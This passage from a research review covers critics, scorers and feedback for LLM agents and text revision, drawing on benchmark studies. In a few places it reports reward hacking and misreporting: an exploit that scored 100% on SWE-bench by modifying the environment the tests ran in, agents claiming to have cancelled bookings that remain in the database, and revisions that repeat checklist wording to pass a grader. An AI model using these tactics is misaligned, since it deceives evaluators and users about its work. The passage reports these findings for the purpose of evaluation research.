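A critic's feedback can also contain the solution itself. With Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of issues when Opus could give detailed feedback, compared with 26.8% when it gave only general advice. In a sample of 50 issues, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the feedback in 23 cases when the feedback was detailed, but in only one case when it was general. Much of the extra gain therefore came from Opus, the stronger model, writing the fix.

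### When interrupting an agent does harm

All six agents in that table resolved fewer than a quarter of the issues without a critic, so the critics had few successful runs to spoil. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that often succeed. Its 0.6-billion-parameter critic predicted failure accurately. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier 94% of the time.

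When the estimated risk of failure passed 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene three times in a run of up to 15 actions. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the success rates were:

| Agent | No critic | Best intervention | Ceiling with a perfect trigger | Ceiling for choosing between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
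| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Qwen3-8B scored 51% when the critic triggered interruptions and 49% when they came at random but equally often. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruption itself. Nearly all the spoiled runs were interrupted at the first or second action, when the agent was already on course for the right answer. More detailed feedback helped Qwen3-8B a little but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

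Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with the same break-even limit as for mathematics: intervention helps only when the agent's success rate is below $R/(R+D)$. Here $R$ is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and $D$ is the share of successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, they measured $R = 0.12$ and $D = 0.56$ for Qwen3-8B, which puts the limit at about 18%. The agent's success rate was 10.7%, so the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of $D$ is rough because a 10.7% success rate gives only about five successes per pass through the 50 tasks.

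Training a critic on the effects of its advice may reduce the damage. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) stopped runs at random points and had a 4B critic write 16 pieces of advice at each one. The agent continued from that point once with each piece of advice, and the critic's reward was 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. At test time, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per run.

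The critic was trained on questions that require several searches, where it raised a 4B agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. The researchers then tested a version of it on simulated airline customer service, where actions change bookings. A 27B Qwen agent succeeded 74.4% of the time alone and 78.1% with the trained critic. With advice from the much larger Kimi K3, which had no such training, the agent's success rate fell to 62.5%. The gain is small for a test of 20 tasks, but the drop with untrained advice is large. Training a critic on one task can also make its advice wrong for another. A second version of the critic lowered the same agent's success rate on a web search test from 48.8% to 44.5%. Polezhaev and colleagues did not compare written advice with numerical scores at equal compute.

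### Scorers and tests

For code, the obvious alternative to a learned scorer is running tests. Tests give direct evidence of what a program does, but they usually can't identify which action introduced a fault, and running a full suite after every action is slow. The tests needed to confirm a fix often don't exist yet, and a scorer can then replace them. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduced a scorer that takes a complete coding run and predicts, yes or no, whether it resolved the issue. Its training labels came from tests, so errors in those tests also affect the scorer.

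Those mistakes are common. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, recount how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% because the tasks' tests might reject valid fixes. Even among the 500 tasks chosen for SWE-bench Verified, later checks found 26 with tests that accepted wrong fixes. One exploit scored 100% without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

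Veritas has a coding agent write a checking program for each task without seeing a solution. These programs tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official tests more often make the opposite error and accept wrong work. In a correction loop, an overly strict checker would keep sending good work back for changes, and each change could break it.

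Zhang and colleagues also tell the checker to trust the final state of the environment over the agent's account of it. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking that is still in the database. In one case, a checker without this rule accepted a run because the conversation included the customer's date of birth, even though the database recorded no identity check.

### Marking errors in a text

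A scorer can mark spans, which are stretches of words that contain an error, or judge the whole text against a list of requirements. For factual errors, it can judge one claim at a time, as does FenCE, a critic that Gandhi and colleagues mention among earlier work.

In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a version of PaLM 2 on texts in which people had marked each error's position, type and severity, with separate scorers for translation, long answers and summaries. In a translation, a major error counts 5 points and a minor one counts 1, so a text with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7. An ordinary PaLM 2 receives the list of errors and rewrites the text.

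The program then accepts or rejects the revision. In the most successful version, it always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text, with probability

$$P = e^{(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})/(4T)}$$

where the score $s$ can be taken as minus the penalty. $T$ starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. A revision that adds one major error has a 21% chance of acceptance in the first round and a 2% chance in the tenth. Early on, the text can therefore get worse on the way to a better version.

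The scorer located errors poorly. In English–German translations, people had also marked only 28% of the characters it marked, and it found only 21% of the characters they had marked. Even so, revisions based on its marks scored within 0.2 points of revisions based on human marks on MetricX, an automatic 100-point quality scale. The rewriting model receives the whole sentence, so an approximate location may be enough, as in StepCo.

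One comparison shows the value of revising only when the scorer finds errors. It found errors in 465 of 2,037 English–German translations. Revising these with the errors marked raised their average quality from 77.0 to 78.6, and the average for the whole set from 83.1 to 83.5. When PaLM 2 was asked to improve every translation without feedback, the average for the whole set fell to 78.9. The flagged translations hardly changed, so the others must have lost about 5.5 points on average.

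Professional translators compared revisions of the flagged translations with the originals. They preferred the revision in 38% of cases and the original in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

### RefineBench and checklists

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics problems and essays in law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 9.9 on average. Language models drafted most of the lists from reference answers, and the researchers edited them. Six experts judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items appropriate.

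GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the list, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. An answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent items therefore passes only 35% of the time.

Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns. In one setting the models reviewed their answers unaided, and in the other they received feedback on the items they had failed. The pass rates include:

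| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Across all the models, unaided review changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. When the models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they fixed most of the items in that half and few of the others.

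Part of the gain from guided revision comes from seeing the grading criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the complete checklist after its first answer, without being told how to revise. Huang and colleagues' writing task had the same problem. The natural control would be to give the model the checklist before its first draft. Many checklist items also come from reference answers, so they can reveal part of the solution. The guided results are best read as an upper limit for a scorer that has an exact list of what a good answer contains.

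### When the guide is also the grader

In RefineBench, GPT-4.1 selects the items to send back and then grades the revision. If it wrongly marks an item as missing, the model being tested may add a sentence that repeats the item's wording. GPT-4.1 then passes the item, and the benchmark records an improvement in an answer that was already adequate. The same grader can't detect this form of score exploitation. The final scores near 100% therefore show that models can revise their answers to pass GPT-4.1's grading, but not how much better a lawyer would find the essays.

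One of Xu and colleagues' measures has the same problem, because the model that marked the errors also checked whether they had been corrected. They report that, by this measure, detailed feedback increased the share of corrected errors by 17% for Chinese–English and 13% for English–German. Their MetricX scores are better evidence because MetricX compares the text with a human translation, which the error-marking model is never given, and the translators' preferences are better still.

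Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained an 8B critic for essays and other writing. Its reward came from gpt-oss-120B, which judged whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect improved. They then varied only the feedback that the writer received, and used the separate evaluator of a test called WritingBench. The drafts had an average score of 72.33:

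| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to revise | +0.97 |
| Generic criticism | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| Comments from gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's comments on this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came from simply revising, and most of the rest depended on comments that fitted the text. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 repeat some of the reward model's judgments, and the two chose the same best revision for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both language models may favour the same style. In a small human evaluation, readers preferred texts from the trained system, but its writer had been trained further on revised texts, so this evaluation doesn't directly test revision at inference time.

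Coding results avoid most of this difficulty. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Opus 4.6 wrote the model feedback for the critics and helped choose the preferred examples, but hidden tests determined whether the agents had fixed the issues.

### What carries over from mathematics

The break-even condition applies to agents unchanged, because it depends only on the numbers of rescued and spoiled runs. For text, the average change in quality among flagged and unflagged drafts can replace those counts, as in the translation example. Revision also needs to be selective for both agents and translation.

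Local revision has much less support. The interventions by Vasudev and colleagues undid only the latest action, but a coding agent may need to return to a choice it made 50 actions earlier. Going back that far requires a scorer that can find the first mistake, which was hard even for the best model on *AgentProcessBench*. None of the agent experiments here compared returning to the first faulty action with restarting completely.

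Sampling baselines also need adapting, because majority voting relies on correct answers matching, and two correct bug fixes or two good essays rarely match. A system can still choose among complete runs, and on HotpotQA the upper bound for this method, which assumes perfect choices, was higher than that for intervention. None of these studies compared revising text using feedback with writing several new drafts using the same total compute.

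The success rates for agents also don't measure the harm from irreversible actions. In a simulation, refunding the wrong customer and giving up each count as one failure, so a trigger tuned on those counts would weight them equally.
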